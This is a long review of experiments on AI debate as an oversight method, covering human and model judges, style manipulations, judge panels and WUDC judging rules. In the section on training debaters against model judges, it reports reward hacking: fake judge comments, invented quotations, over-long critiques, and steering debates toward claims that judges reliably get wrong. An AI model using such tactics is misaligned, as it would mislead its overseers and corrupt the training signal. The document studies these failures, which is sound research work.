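Random assignment can also show whether the way a debater argues changes the verdict. Liu and colleagues at Brown University took debates about detective stories and altered how one side argued, sometimes the side accusing the real culprit and sometimes the side accusing an innocent suspect. If judges move towards the altered side in both cases, they are responding to something other than who committed the crime.

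In one of the four stories, a diamond necklace disappears during a cocktail party. A guest, Fiona Duncan, took it, and the clue is the marks her high heels left in the bedroom carpet. The other debater accuses Colonel Barrow, whose baggy suit has pockets large enough to hide a necklace. The researchers chose him because readers of the full story had found him the most suspicious of the innocent suspects.

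Both debaters were language models. They could use anything in the story but could not invent facts. Each first recounted facts that suited its side, without accusing anyone, then argued its case, and finally answered the other side.

Each story had one plain debate and 16 altered ones, because the researchers applied four manipulations to each side and made two versions of each:

4 stories × (1 plain + 4 manipulations × 2 sides × 2 versions) = 68 debates

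A debater using anchoring keeps returning to one early reason for suspicion and asks whether anything outweighs it. Each fallacy debate contains one of seven kinds of bad reasoning, such as pretending there are only two possible explanations. In the jargon debates, a debater restates ordinary facts in legal or technical language. For example, a small discrepancy about time might become "a localized temporal inconsistency". In the verbosity debates, one debater speaks for longer and gives an additional reason.

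### One practice debate and a timed reading

The judges in the two earlier debate experiments had practised for at least a week. Liu and colleagues recruited their judges through the research site Prolific and gave them one short practice debate. The judges first had to answer a question about the purpose of the task, and anyone who failed it twice could not continue. They then all saw the same practice debate, chose a side and immediately learned the correct answer, with an explanation of how to compare the two sides' evidence.

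Each person then judged one of the 68 debates. They had to open the speeches in order, and a countdown kept them on each speech for the time it would take to read it at 600 words per minute. Most people read much more slowly than that, so the countdown stopped judges from clicking straight through but didn't ensure careful reading. A judge could finish a whole debate in 61 to 83 seconds, depending on its length.

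Judges received $4.50 for about 15 minutes' work, plus a $0.50 bonus if they picked the right side. The researchers had planned a $1 bonus but halved it for budget reasons. After giving a verdict, judges rated their confidence and could explain their reasoning. The questionnaire mentioned bias only after that, so that the question wouldn't put judges on their guard.

Of the 400 people who finished, the researchers excluded two who couldn't say what had happened in the story and 29 who had read faster than 400 words per minute, leaving 369. The researchers' preregistered plan didn't mention a reading-speed limit. Adding one probably matters little, because even if the manipulations had no effect on those 29 people, including them would have reduced the average effect by less than a tenth.

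### A shift of 8.6 points

To estimate the effect, Liu and colleagues called the side that spoke first A and the other B, and fitted

log-odds of choosing A = α + βX

X is 1 if the manipulation was on side A, −1 if it was on side B and 0 in a plain debate. A positive β means judges moved towards the manipulated side. The fit gave α = 0.448 and β = 0.366.

| Manipulated side | Judges | Chose A | Chose A, according to the model |
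|---|---|---|---|
| A | 148 | 66.9% | 69.3% |
| Neither | 72 | 70.8% | 61.0% |
| B | 149 | 49.7% | 52.0% |

The shift is half the difference between the model's figures for A and B, because moving a manipulation from B to A changes both sides. It is 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002).

The plain debates fit this pattern less well. Side A did slightly worse with a manipulation than without one, while side B's share rose from 29.2% to 50.3%. The model assumes both sides gain equally on the log-odds scale, and testing that assumption on the published counts gives a p-value of about 0.05. The imbalance could be chance, but it could also mean the manipulations mainly helped the side that was behind. The comparison between manipulated A and manipulated B is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the 72 plain verdicts.

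The published counts imply that judges correctly named the culprit about 60% of the time when the manipulation was applied to the side making the correct accusation, and about 43% of the time when it was applied to the other side.

But in the plain debates, judges were right only 51% of the time, which is close to guessing, and people who can't tell which side is right are easy to sway. In Khan and colleagues' debates, judges were right 88% of the time. If the manipulations had the same effect on the log-odds there, they would shift the verdicts by only about 4 percentage points. Judges with better evidence might also resist rhetoric more than this calculation assumes.

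Judges' confidence did not predict their accuracy. The 107 judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. More confident judges were also slightly more likely to choose the manipulated side, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.048). Keeping only the confident verdicts, which Khan and colleagues did with some success, would not have helped here.

### Four estimates, none significant alone

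| Manipulation | Shift towards the manipulated side | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 | 0.105 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 | 0.201 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 | 0.201 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 | 0.052 |

All four estimates favor the manipulated side, but each interval includes zero. Only 72 to 76 judges saw each manipulation, and an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point shift would have required about 280.

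A test found no significant difference between the four manipulations (p = 0.956), but the intervals are so wide that jargon could still be harmless and verbosity could have twice the average effect. The experiment is good evidence that the manipulations worked as a group, but poor evidence about any one of them.

### Which manipulations were only style?

The jargon debates come closest to changing style alone, because the researchers kept the same facts and arguments and changed the wording. Anchoring also changes the emphasis, because the debater frames the argument around one reason and later returns to it. This takes up space in a short speech and shows the judge what to treat as central.

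Verbosity changes the evidence a judge receives. In the necklace story, the researchers' main reason for suspecting Fiona was the heel marks, and their second was that she had brought a purse that could have hidden the necklace. The plain case against her used only the first reason, while the verbose case used both and added a reason to think the other suspect was innocent. To test length alone, the researchers could have repeated the first reason in more words.

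The fallacies change the reasoning. A debater who treats one suspicious act as proof of a suspect's character has made a new and weaker argument. Judges who accept it are making a mistake, but it isn't style bias, because the claims have changed.

The effect remains when these two manipulations are left out. Combining the estimates for anchoring and jargon according to their standard errors gives a shift of roughly 8 points, with an interval from just above 0 to about 16. So the experiment provides some evidence of style bias in debates, but much weaker evidence than the headline p-value of 0.002 suggests.

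### Debates that had already moved a model judge

Before showing the debates to people, Liu and colleagues had six language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judge both the plain and altered versions of each debate. The researchers kept an altered debate only if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it. Otherwise, they regenerated the speeches.

The 8.6 points therefore come from manipulations that had already worked on at least one model. Typical jargon or verbosity might have a smaller effect. For AI safety, this selection is partly realistic, since a debater trained to win would also keep whatever worked on its judge. The figure is less informative about debaters who just happen to write in a technical style.

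The filter also makes it harder to know what caused the shift. When a language model rewrites speeches, some versions will be clearer or better argued by chance. The researchers selected the manipulated speeches, but not the plain ones, for their effect on the model judges, so some of the 8.6 points may come from picking the more persuasive of several drafts. A fairer control would be to rewrite the plain speeches without adding manipulation and filter them the same way. If those speeches also gained several points, less of the shift would be due to rhetoric.

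For debate as a safety method, it matters even more that the researchers rewrote one side's speeches without changing the opponent's, so the opponent couldn't object to a false choice, translate the jargon or answer the verbose side's additional reason. This is good practice for measuring the effect of the rewriting, but Irving and colleagues proposed debate precisely because an opponent can point out such faults. Liu and colleagues write that rhetoric can influence judges even when the other side has a chance to respond, but their opponents never had a chance to respond to the changes.

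A follow-up could let the opponent give a new speech after the manipulation and measure how much of the shift remains. If an alert opponent removed most of it, the result would support debate. If the shift remained, that would be much stronger evidence than the current experiment provides against the hope that lies are harder to tell than to refute.

The interval also leaves out uncertainty from the choice of stories. It was computed by resampling the judges, so it describes how the result might vary with different people judging the same debates. There were only four stories, and about five people read each altered debate. New stories might give a larger or smaller shift than new judges would.

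### Did judges notice?

After giving their verdicts, 55% of the judges in manipulated debates reported noticing some bias, but so did 49% of those in plain debates, where the researchers had added none. Of the 297 judges in manipulated debates, 88 (30%) correctly identified the manipulated side, and 33 (11%) also identified the kind of manipulation. Judges recognized verbosity most often, and 21% of those who saw it named both the side and the type, compared with about 8% for each of the other manipulations.

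The 30% of judges who identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges (p = 0.014). Liu and colleagues suggest that recognizing a manipulation may lead judges to discount it.

That may be right, but the order of the questions allows another explanation. Judges gave their verdict first and named the more biased side afterwards. Someone who has just decided that side B is wrong may well call B biased, whether or not they noticed any bias while reading. If enough judges did this, those who rejected the manipulated side would name it as biased more often, producing the same gap. The many reports of bias in plain debates make this more plausible. Asking half the judges about bias before the verdict would help test this explanation, although the question itself might make them more suspicious.

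Noticing the manipulation didn't make judges more accurate, either. Those who identified the manipulated side were right 52% of the time, and the rest 51%. This isn't surprising, because the manipulated side was correct in about half the debates, so a judge who rejected every speech full of jargon would reject true accusations as well as false ones.

People who said they were familiar with the manipulation in their debate were no better at resisting it. Experience of judging or taking part in debates did not consistently help either, though familiarity and experience were both self-reported.

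### The advantage of speaking first

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates, the gap was wider, at 75% against 32%. Measured the same way as the 8.6 points for rhetoric, the overall gap is a shift of about 11 points towards the first speaker. If speaking order caused this shift, order mattered at least as much as the manipulations.

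The design can't establish that, because each story had a fixed speaking order. The true side always spoke first in the stories about the necklace and a missing quarterback, and second in those about a briefcase and a stolen trophy. Liu and colleagues write that balancing the order across stories let them estimate its effect without confounding, but four stories are too few to balance out the other differences between them.

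Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% for the quarterback story, 66% for the necklace, 51% for the trophy and 29% for the briefcase. The true side had spoken first in the two stories with the highest accuracy. If order made no difference and the researchers had assigned it at random, this would happen one time in six. The published p-value is below 0.001 because the researchers calculated it as if each of the 369 verdicts came from a different story.

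Other figures in the paper suggest that the stories' difficulty isn't the whole explanation. On the website the stories came from, readers of the full text called the culprit guilty far more often than the rival in the quarterback story (1,463 votes to 289) and the trophy story (1,161 to 190). The margins were smaller for the necklace (1,040 to 913) and the briefcase (830 to 594). Each speaking order therefore had one apparently easy story and one harder one. In the plain debates, the six model judges also chose correctly more often when the true side spoke second (8 times out of 12) than when it spoke first (5 out of 12).

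Neither comparison is conclusive, because the human judges never saw the full stories and may have been convinced by different speeches than the models were. Judges also chose the manipulated side 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. But within each story, the first speaker always accused the same suspect, so the difference may be due only to a stronger case against that suspect.

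Researchers can test whether judges prefer the first speaker by showing half of them each debate with the sides in the opposite order, writing new rebuttals where the old ones no longer make sense. Even before the result is known, anyone who uses debate verdicts for training can randomise the order so that such a preference doesn't consistently reward one debater. Any such preference would still distort individual verdicts.

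### Would a checklist help?

Liu and colleagues suggest that judges should assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments separately before choosing a winner. They cite research in which structured procedures reduced the differences between courtroom judges' decisions. Greater consistency doesn't show that the decisions were more often right. The researchers didn't test this approach themselves.

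A checklist might work better against some manipulations than others. Asking whether a conclusion follows from the evidence could expose a fallacy, but asking how many pieces of evidence support each side could make verbosity more effective, because the longer speech would score higher. A judge might also give technical language a high mark for rigour. In Wu and Aji's experiment with planted errors, asking about accuracy separately barely helped crowd workers.

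Speeches with deliberate fallacies passed a model judge's screening before the debates were used. The model judge scored every debate on six criteria, including evidence, argumentation and responsiveness, and each side needed at least 27 points out of 30. A side could lose three points on argumentation and still pass, so the model judge may have deducted points for some of the fallacies without rejecting the speeches.

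Judges who based their explanations on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for other judges. This difference might seem to justify putting "look for physical evidence" at the top of a checklist.

But most of the advantage comes from the necklace story, where judges who cited physical evidence were right in 29 of 34 cases, while judges who cited something else were right in 4 of 16. The heel marks there point to Fiona, the culprit, so judges who accused her were likely to mention them. In the quarterback story, judges who relied on physical evidence were right less often than the others (63% against 76%). Citing physical evidence didn't protect judges from rhetoric either, since those who cited it in manipulated debates chose the manipulated side 69% of the time.

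A more promising item would ask judges to check a debater's claims instead of trusting them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports a similar lack of checking among model judges. One model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the answer less often after seeing the critic's response. Because these problems occurred together, the five pairings can't show which one mattered, or whether telling the judge to check would have helped.

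To test checklists, researchers could randomly assign judges to work with or without one, then show both groups the same debates. They should measure accuracy as well as the shift towards the manipulated side, since a checklist could reduce the shift without improving accuracy. If each person judged one debate, detecting a halving of the 8.6-point shift would take about 2,600 judges in each group, seven times as many as Liu and colleagues had in total. Fewer people would be needed if each judged several debates.

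### Training debaters against model judges

Liu and colleagues told their debaters which manipulations to use. To study whether debaters would learn such tactics on their own, researchers have trained language models to win over model judges. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reported an early success in making judges more accurate, after previous attempts had failed to do so significantly.

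The 2026 experiments looked more closely at reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit its judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition-style maths problems. RLAIF is RLHF with a model judge in place of human raters. The judge was a weaker model that stayed fixed during training. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

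In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether it was correct. The judge's approval kept rising, but the share of correct answers rose and then fell. The model had learned to sound authoritative and to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge.

In the debate version, a critic argued that the solution was wrong, and the judge then voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic received the rest. With the critic, the judge's verdicts tracked the correct answers for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers.

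The lack of a later fall in accuracy matters more than the small difference between the peaks, because nobody can tell when to stop training without knowing the correct answers. Slower learning may explain part of the stability, since the researchers used a quarter of the usual learning rate for debate and only about half of each batch trained the solver. But accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there, so slow learning probably isn't the full explanation.

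Debate also let the critic exploit the judge's preference for length. In early trials without a word limit, critiques grew longer and the critic soon won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues think this will probably happen unless researchers restrict the players. Limits of up to 150 words prevented it but left less room to explain a subtle mistake.

The critic's instructions had little lasting effect. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, because objecting earned it more reward. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations and relied on emphatic formatting, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable, but the solver's replies also became more aggressive.

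Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) found a similar mixture in *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*. Answers became more accurate, but according to Kenton and colleagues, the critic also won over the judge with spurious criticisms. They suggest that the maths problems in that study were too easy for the model, so it had less to gain from solving them better.

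Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, imitated training by generating several responses and keeping the one that did best with the judge. Where this led debaters to exploit the judge, adding rounds of debate reduced the exploitation. Selecting the critic's responses as well as the proposer's made no clear difference. But in preliminary trials, Kenton and colleagues found no benefit from a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver, so it is unclear how much training the critic needs.

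These experiments used maths, code and logic problems, and the judges were all language models. A human judge wouldn't be fooled by a comment pretending to be their own, but might well trust a confident criticism or an invented quotation they couldn't check. The debates that Liu and colleagues showed to people had all swayed at least one model judge first, and they swayed people too, which suggests that some tactics work on both. Because people saw only debates that had passed this filter, the results don't show how well a model's reaction predicts a person's.

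## Judges' prior beliefs and panels of judges

Judges may favor one side before a debate starts. For example, a judge might be 80% sure that answer A is correct, read a debate in which A's side is far more polished, and end up 65% sure of A. The judge still picks A, although the debate made them less confident in it. A researcher who recorded only the verdict might count it as evidence that polish persuades judges or, if A is correct, that debate helps judges reach the correct answer.

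Random assignment solves part of this problem. If researchers randomly choose which side's arguments to polish, judges' starting beliefs should balance out across the groups, and the difference between the groups still measures the effect of style. But that difference doesn't show whether a debate corrected judges who were wrong or kept judges who were already right from being misled. Researchers need each judge's answer before and after the debate to find that out. This mattered less in the experiments with science fiction stories, because nearly all the judges started close to 50%.

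### Judges with opposing views on COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views on COVID-19, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had already checked against journal articles. One was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. In each session, the judge first called a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then questioned either two debaters or one consultant over three rounds and answered again. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite both reliable and misleading web pages. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy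 sessions.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Judges were 10 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but they were about 2 points more accurate at the start, so only about 8 points of the gap arose during the sessions. Debate's lead was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 points among sceptics, and the second figure could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two groups is only suggestive (p = 0.13).

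Before the sessions, sceptics were almost as accurate as mainstream judges, so their general views were evidently a poor guide to whether they would get a specific claim right. For example, someone who distrusts all masks may readily agree that cloth ones are worse than surgical ones. The study therefore shows how debate affects people with opposing opinions, but it provides less evidence about people whose opinions lead them to wrong answers.

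The consultancy results depended heavily on whether the consultant was honest. The published counts imply that judges were right in 84% of sessions with an honest consultant and 37% with a dishonest one. With dishonest consultants, sceptics were right in 47% of sessions and mainstream judges in 29%. By Rahman and colleagues' counts, judges switched to the consultant's answer in about 60% of the sessions in which the consultant disagreed with them, although the researchers write that such disagreement often triggered resistance.

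The order of the sessions and the selection of judges weaken the comparison between debates and consultancies. All 68 judges did the consultancies first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Practice and selection could both have raised accuracy in the debates, though neither would explain why mainstream judges became less accurate during consultancies.

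### Confidence before and after

The judges' average Brier score, for which lower is better, improved from 0.272 to 0.231 in debates and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 in consultancies. Some of the improvement in debates came from judges answering more questions correctly. If judges are right a fraction p of the time and always state p as their confidence, their average score is p(1 − p). This formula gives 0.233 at their accuracy before the debates and 0.210 at their accuracy afterwards. Higher accuracy explains about 0.023 of the 0.041 improvement, and a better match between confidence and accuracy explains the rest.

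In consultancies, judges became more confident but their accuracy barely changed, so almost all of the damage came from the added confidence.

The scores are harder to interpret on their own because some judges rated their confidence at 40 or below. On a true-or-false question, anyone who thinks their answer has a 30% chance of being right should choose the other one. These judges probably meant "I'm guessing", but the formula treats a rating of 30 as a probability and gives a penalty of 0.49 when the answer is right. A scale from 50 to 100 would have avoided this problem.

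### Right and wrong beliefs in equal numbers

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), by Carro, Mester and colleagues, 507 people answered questions about ten scientific topics that few people know well. Each person first chose between a true and a false statement about the general topic, for example about whether anyone has built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers kept the numbers of people with right and wrong beliefs roughly equal by randomly dropping some of the larger group when necessary.

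The next, more specific question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research into them and gave up. Someone who thinks such aircraft never existed will naturally choose the second answer. In the main debate experiment, 92 people answered a question of this kind, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after a correction for multiple tests). Among 80 people who talked to a consultant instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

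The starting figure of 41.3% is below chance, partly by design. People with the right general belief started at 61.7% and people with the wrong one at 20.0%, because the researchers wrote the false specific answers to fit the false general belief. They also chose the mix of the two groups, so a random sample of the public might start higher or lower.

The final figure of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing either, because with 92 people the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 67%. People who began with the wrong general belief reached only 44.4%. Debate undid much of the harm from their mistaken beliefs but didn't make them reliable judges.

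The debate group started 10 points below the consultancy group, so it also had more room to improve. A fairer comparison separates judges by whether their first answer was right. The published figures from both studies allow this:

| Study and protocol | Started right and stayed right | Started wrong and ended right |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 85% | 45% |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 69% | 46% |
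| Scientific topics, debate | 89% | 35% |
| Scientific topics, consultancy | 56% | 41% |

In both studies, consultancy corrected wrong answers about as often as debate did. Debate's advantage came from judges who started with the right answer and kept it. This makes sense because about half the consultants argued for the wrong answer, with no opponent to reply. Fewer judges changed their answers in debates than in consultancies, but without the judges' first answers, readers could easily have concluded the opposite.

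Average accuracy can also stay nearly the same while groups of judges move in opposite directions. Carro and colleagues instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either the right or the wrong general belief and then judge the debates. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 52.3% to 50.8%, but copies with the right belief rose from 91.4% to 93.4%, and copies with the wrong belief fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. Each change could be due to chance, though larger shifts in the same directions appeared when the final question was about a related subtopic. The models may have been playing their assigned roles, so this is weak evidence about how people with firm beliefs respond.

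Neither study manipulated style, unlike the experiment by Liu and colleagues. Rahman and colleagues had two language models label the persuasion strategies in the transcripts, and found that debaters mostly pointed to conflicting evidence and rarely tried to build rapport or tell stories. But these labels don't show what changed the judges' minds. Some judges may have moved to the right answer because the honest debater happened to write better. To find out, researchers could record each judge's starting belief, polish one randomly chosen side's writing without changing its claims, and measure how far the judge's belief shifts.

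### What a majority vote can cancel

If single judges are unreliable, a panel might do better. Suppose three judges are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

If three judges are each right 60% of the time and make their errors independently, their majority is right 64.8% of the time, and adding more judges would raise this further. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result in 1785. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three is less accurate than a single judge, at 35.2%.

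*When Consensus Acquits* explains that standard theory assumes judges' signals are independent once the truth is fixed. Judges who vote separately can still break this assumption by making the same mistakes. For example, each judge might be right 75% of the time in three-quarters of debates, but only 15% of the time in the remaining quarter, where a confident liar misleads most people. Each judge is then right 60% of the time on average, and a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time, the same as if every debate were equally hard. With 101 judges, the majority would be right about 98% of the time if every debate were equally hard, but is right only 75% of the time here. Adding judges cancels out random mistakes, but it also makes the majority almost certain to be wrong in the debates where most judges are misled.

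A formula in *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, expresses the same limit. If each of K judges is wrong with probability ε, and the correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, then

variance of the share of judges who are wrong = ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

The variance shrinks towards zero as the panel grows if the judges' errors are uncorrelated, but it never falls below half its value for a single judge if the correlation is 0.5. The study's best three-model jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than its best single judge, because the top models shared most of their mistakes.

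Model judges can also err mostly in one direction. Elasky and colleagues found that in 14 of 20 combinations of models and protocols, at least 70% of the model judge's errors were approvals of wrong answers. A panel of such judges would tend to approve the same wrong answers.

### Voting and discussion among people

Carro and colleagues tested panels of people by reanalyzing verdicts they already had. They sorted 216 judges into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate but never met, then calculated how each group would have voted.

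| Rule | Groups right before debate | Groups right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 31 of 72 (43.1%) | 45 of 72 (62.5%) |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 33 of 72 (45.8%) | 47 of 72 (65.3%) |

Weighted voting had the highest final accuracy of any method tried with people, but it beat the simple majority by only two groups, the same lead it had before the debate.

Both rules gained 19.4 points, more than individual judges did, but the size of the gain is misleading because a majority vote moves accuracy away from 50% in either direction. It can lower a starting accuracy that was already below 50% and raise a final accuracy above it. Across the three experiments that supplied the verdicts, individual judges were right 58.6% of the time after the debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would produce a correct majority 62.8% of the time, close to the 62.5% observed.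 But with only 72 groups, the interval runs from about 51% to 73%, so the result is also compatible with no benefit from voting.

A group's makeup mattered far more than its voting rule. After the debate, the majority vote was right in 83.3% of groups where most members started with the right general belief, and in 41.7% of groups where most started with the wrong one. The researchers created equal numbers of both kinds of group, so randomly chosen panels would do worse than the average in the table on a topic that most of the public misunderstands.

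Weighting by confidence makes sense if confident judges are right more often, as they were in these debates, but adding up percentages isn't the best way to do it. Suppose one judge is 90% sure of A, while the other two are 70% and 60% sure of B. B wins the simple majority, and it also wins the weighted vote by 130 to 90. If the judges are well calibrated, their errors are independent and neither answer was more likely at the start, the odds in favor of A are

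(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.3 / 0.7) × (0.4 / 0.6) ≈ 2.6

That gives A about a 72% chance of being correct. Multiplying odds makes full use of the judges' confidence, but one overconfident judge who says 99% can outweigh several careful ones. A project would have to check that the judges' confidence is well calibrated before using this rule.

Group discussion did not measurably improve judges' accuracy. After reading a debate and answering, 127 people joined text chats in groups of two to four. The chats lasted 3 to 10 minutes, and a coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. The number of people with the right answer went from 80 before the chats to 79 after, as seven switched from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. Average confidence still rose from 65.8% to 71.1%. All the members of a group had read the same debate, so they may have had little new information to share.

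In another experiment, 105 people each discussed a debate with two language models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, an increase that could be due to chance.

Discussion could lower accuracy when the judges were copies of one model. The accuracy of panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when they had to reach a consensus. In panels of seven that didn't have to agree, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the members were varied, but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.1% when they were identical models. Members of the varied panels differed in both their underlying models and the personal characteristics the researchers had assigned to them, so the result doesn't show which kind of variety helped.

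### The case for diverse juries

Debaters trained to win have a reason to look for their judges' weaknesses. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) lists biased judgment as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) proposes juries as a possible defense. Carro and colleagues summarize the second paper's argument and test parts of it.

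A dishonest debater can't plan around a judge's random mistakes, but if the judge reliably gets a certain kind of claim wrong, the debater can steer the debate towards such a claim and win. High average accuracy then gives little protection, because the debater needs only one claim on which the judge fails. Voudouris and colleagues therefore stress the worst case among the claims a debater can reach. A jury whose members have different biases could help, since the debater would have to find a claim that misleads most of them.

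Suppose a dishonest debater can choose among 1,000 claims, and each judge would get 5% of them wrong. Against a single judge, about 50 claims would work. Against three judges with unrelated errors, the share that misleads a majority is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007

About seven claims would still work, so the jury makes the debater's search harder but not impossible. If all three judges make the same errors, the debater still has 50 claims to choose from, and adding more judges doesn't reduce that number. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues also predict this, and the panels of identical models fit the prediction.

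It is hard to assemble a jury whose members have different style biases. Jurors of different ages, professions and politics may still almost all trust a confident tone. Recruiters would need to measure how each person responds to style, for example with pairs of answers that make the same claims in different tones, and then choose people whose biases differ. Even then, a debater trained against the jury might find a weakness that most members still share.

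Carro and colleagues didn't test voting by diverse model panels, and their debaters argued for assigned statements instead of searching for claims that would fool the judges. A direct test would train debaters against a single judge, a uniform jury and a diverse one, then compare how often the dishonest side wins. It should also include a longer debate as an alternative to a larger jury. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their model judge, letting the solver reply to the critic restored accuracy almost to the level the stronger judge had reached without a reply.

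## Grading debates that have no correct answer

In the debates about detective stories and COVID-19, researchers could check each verdict against a known answer. Nobody can do that for a motion such as "This city should make its buses free", because reasonable people disagree about how a city should spend its money. A judge can still decide which side argued better, as judges at debating tournaments have done for decades.

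The World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC) is an international contest for student debaters. Its *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023) uses text that experienced judges first compiled for the 2015 championships. According to WUDC, organizers overhauled the manual in 2021 and updated it again for 2026, so the current rules may differ in detail from the 2023 edition.

### The ordinary intelligent voter

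Each WUDC debate has four teams of two, two on each side of the motion, and the judges rank the teams from first to fourth. Under the manual, judges should imagine themselves as an "ordinary intelligent voter" who follows the news, has no specialist knowledge and hasn't made up their mind about the topic. In the debate about buses, a judge who is a transport economist should ignore research that no team mentioned, and a judge who always drives should consider the arguments for free fares fairly.

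The manual says that few real people, if any, are like this voter. Judges are not supposed to predict how a real audience would react, and WUDC specifically rejects the argument that an irrational speech would have persuaded an ordinary voter. Personal opinion can still affect the verdict, because judges may give little weight to claims that seem seriously implausible, and that judgment depends partly on what they already believe.

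Debaters call the reasons in a speech "matter" and the way the speaker expresses them "manner", or style. WUDC judges don't score the two separately. Style earns credit only for getting a reason across, so a powerful sentence without a reason earns nothing, and neither does a good reason that the judges can't understand. A strong accent counts against a speaker only if the judges can't follow the words despite their best efforts.

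This rule can be hard to apply. The manual contrasts a bland warning about "a rise in subsistence level deprivation" with a vivid one about pushing impoverished people into life-threatening poverty. The manual treats the vivid version as better because that wording conveys why the outcome matters. But "life-threatening" is also a stronger claim, and a judge who rewards it for style may be giving credit for something the speaker hasn't shown.

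The Reagan Foundation's *Official Judge Handbook* similarly asks judges to act as the average American voter, but it also asks them to lower the scores of debaters who use debate terminology. At WUDC, jargon hurts a speaker only if it makes an argument harder to understand.

### Scores, trainees and panels

WUDC judges also give each speaker a score from 50 to 100. An average speech should get 75, and most scores fall between the high 60s and the low 80s. The manual says there is "no metaphysical truth" about what a speech worth 82 looks like, so judges should follow the standard of the whole group of judges instead of their own. Each team's combined score must also be higher than that of any team ranked below it.

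A strict panel can affect the tournament because speaker scores break ties between teams with equal team points. If a panel scores every speaker two points lower than another panel would have, each team in that room loses four speaker points, which could keep it out of the knockout rounds.

New judges can prepare with a five-part course described in WUDC's *Training Resources*. At the championships, judges with little experience may start as trainees, who rank the teams and join the discussion but can't vote. Most get a vote after one or two rounds, especially if other judges give them good feedback. This tests them on real debates, with their colleagues' opinion as the standard.

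Debaters also give feedback on the judge who announces the result. This feedback is meant to show how well judges explain their decisions, and the manual warns debaters that they can't reliably judge a debate they took part in. Their feedback is therefore better evidence of clear explanation than of sound judgment.

Each panel has about 15 minutes to agree on a ranking. The chair first asks the other judges for their rankings, then steers the discussion towards the teams they disagree about. If they can't reach consensus, they vote, and the chair breaks ties. Judges shouldn't bargain over places in the ranking to give everyone part of what they wanted, because nobody could then give a coherent reason for the result. According to the manual, even a unanimous panel has to review its reasons, because agreement doesn't prove the judges are right.

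The panel submits a single ranking, so tournament results don't show how often judges agreed before they talked. Organizers could find out by collecting written rankings first. Four teams form six pairs, and two judges who disagree only about second and third place put five of those pairs in the same order. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, is then

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs = (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67

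Judges who ranked the teams at random would have an average tau of 0, and any two of them would give the same ranking in one debate out of 24 on average. Measuring agreement again after the discussion would show how much closer the actual judges' rankings had become.

### Fifteen raters for every speech

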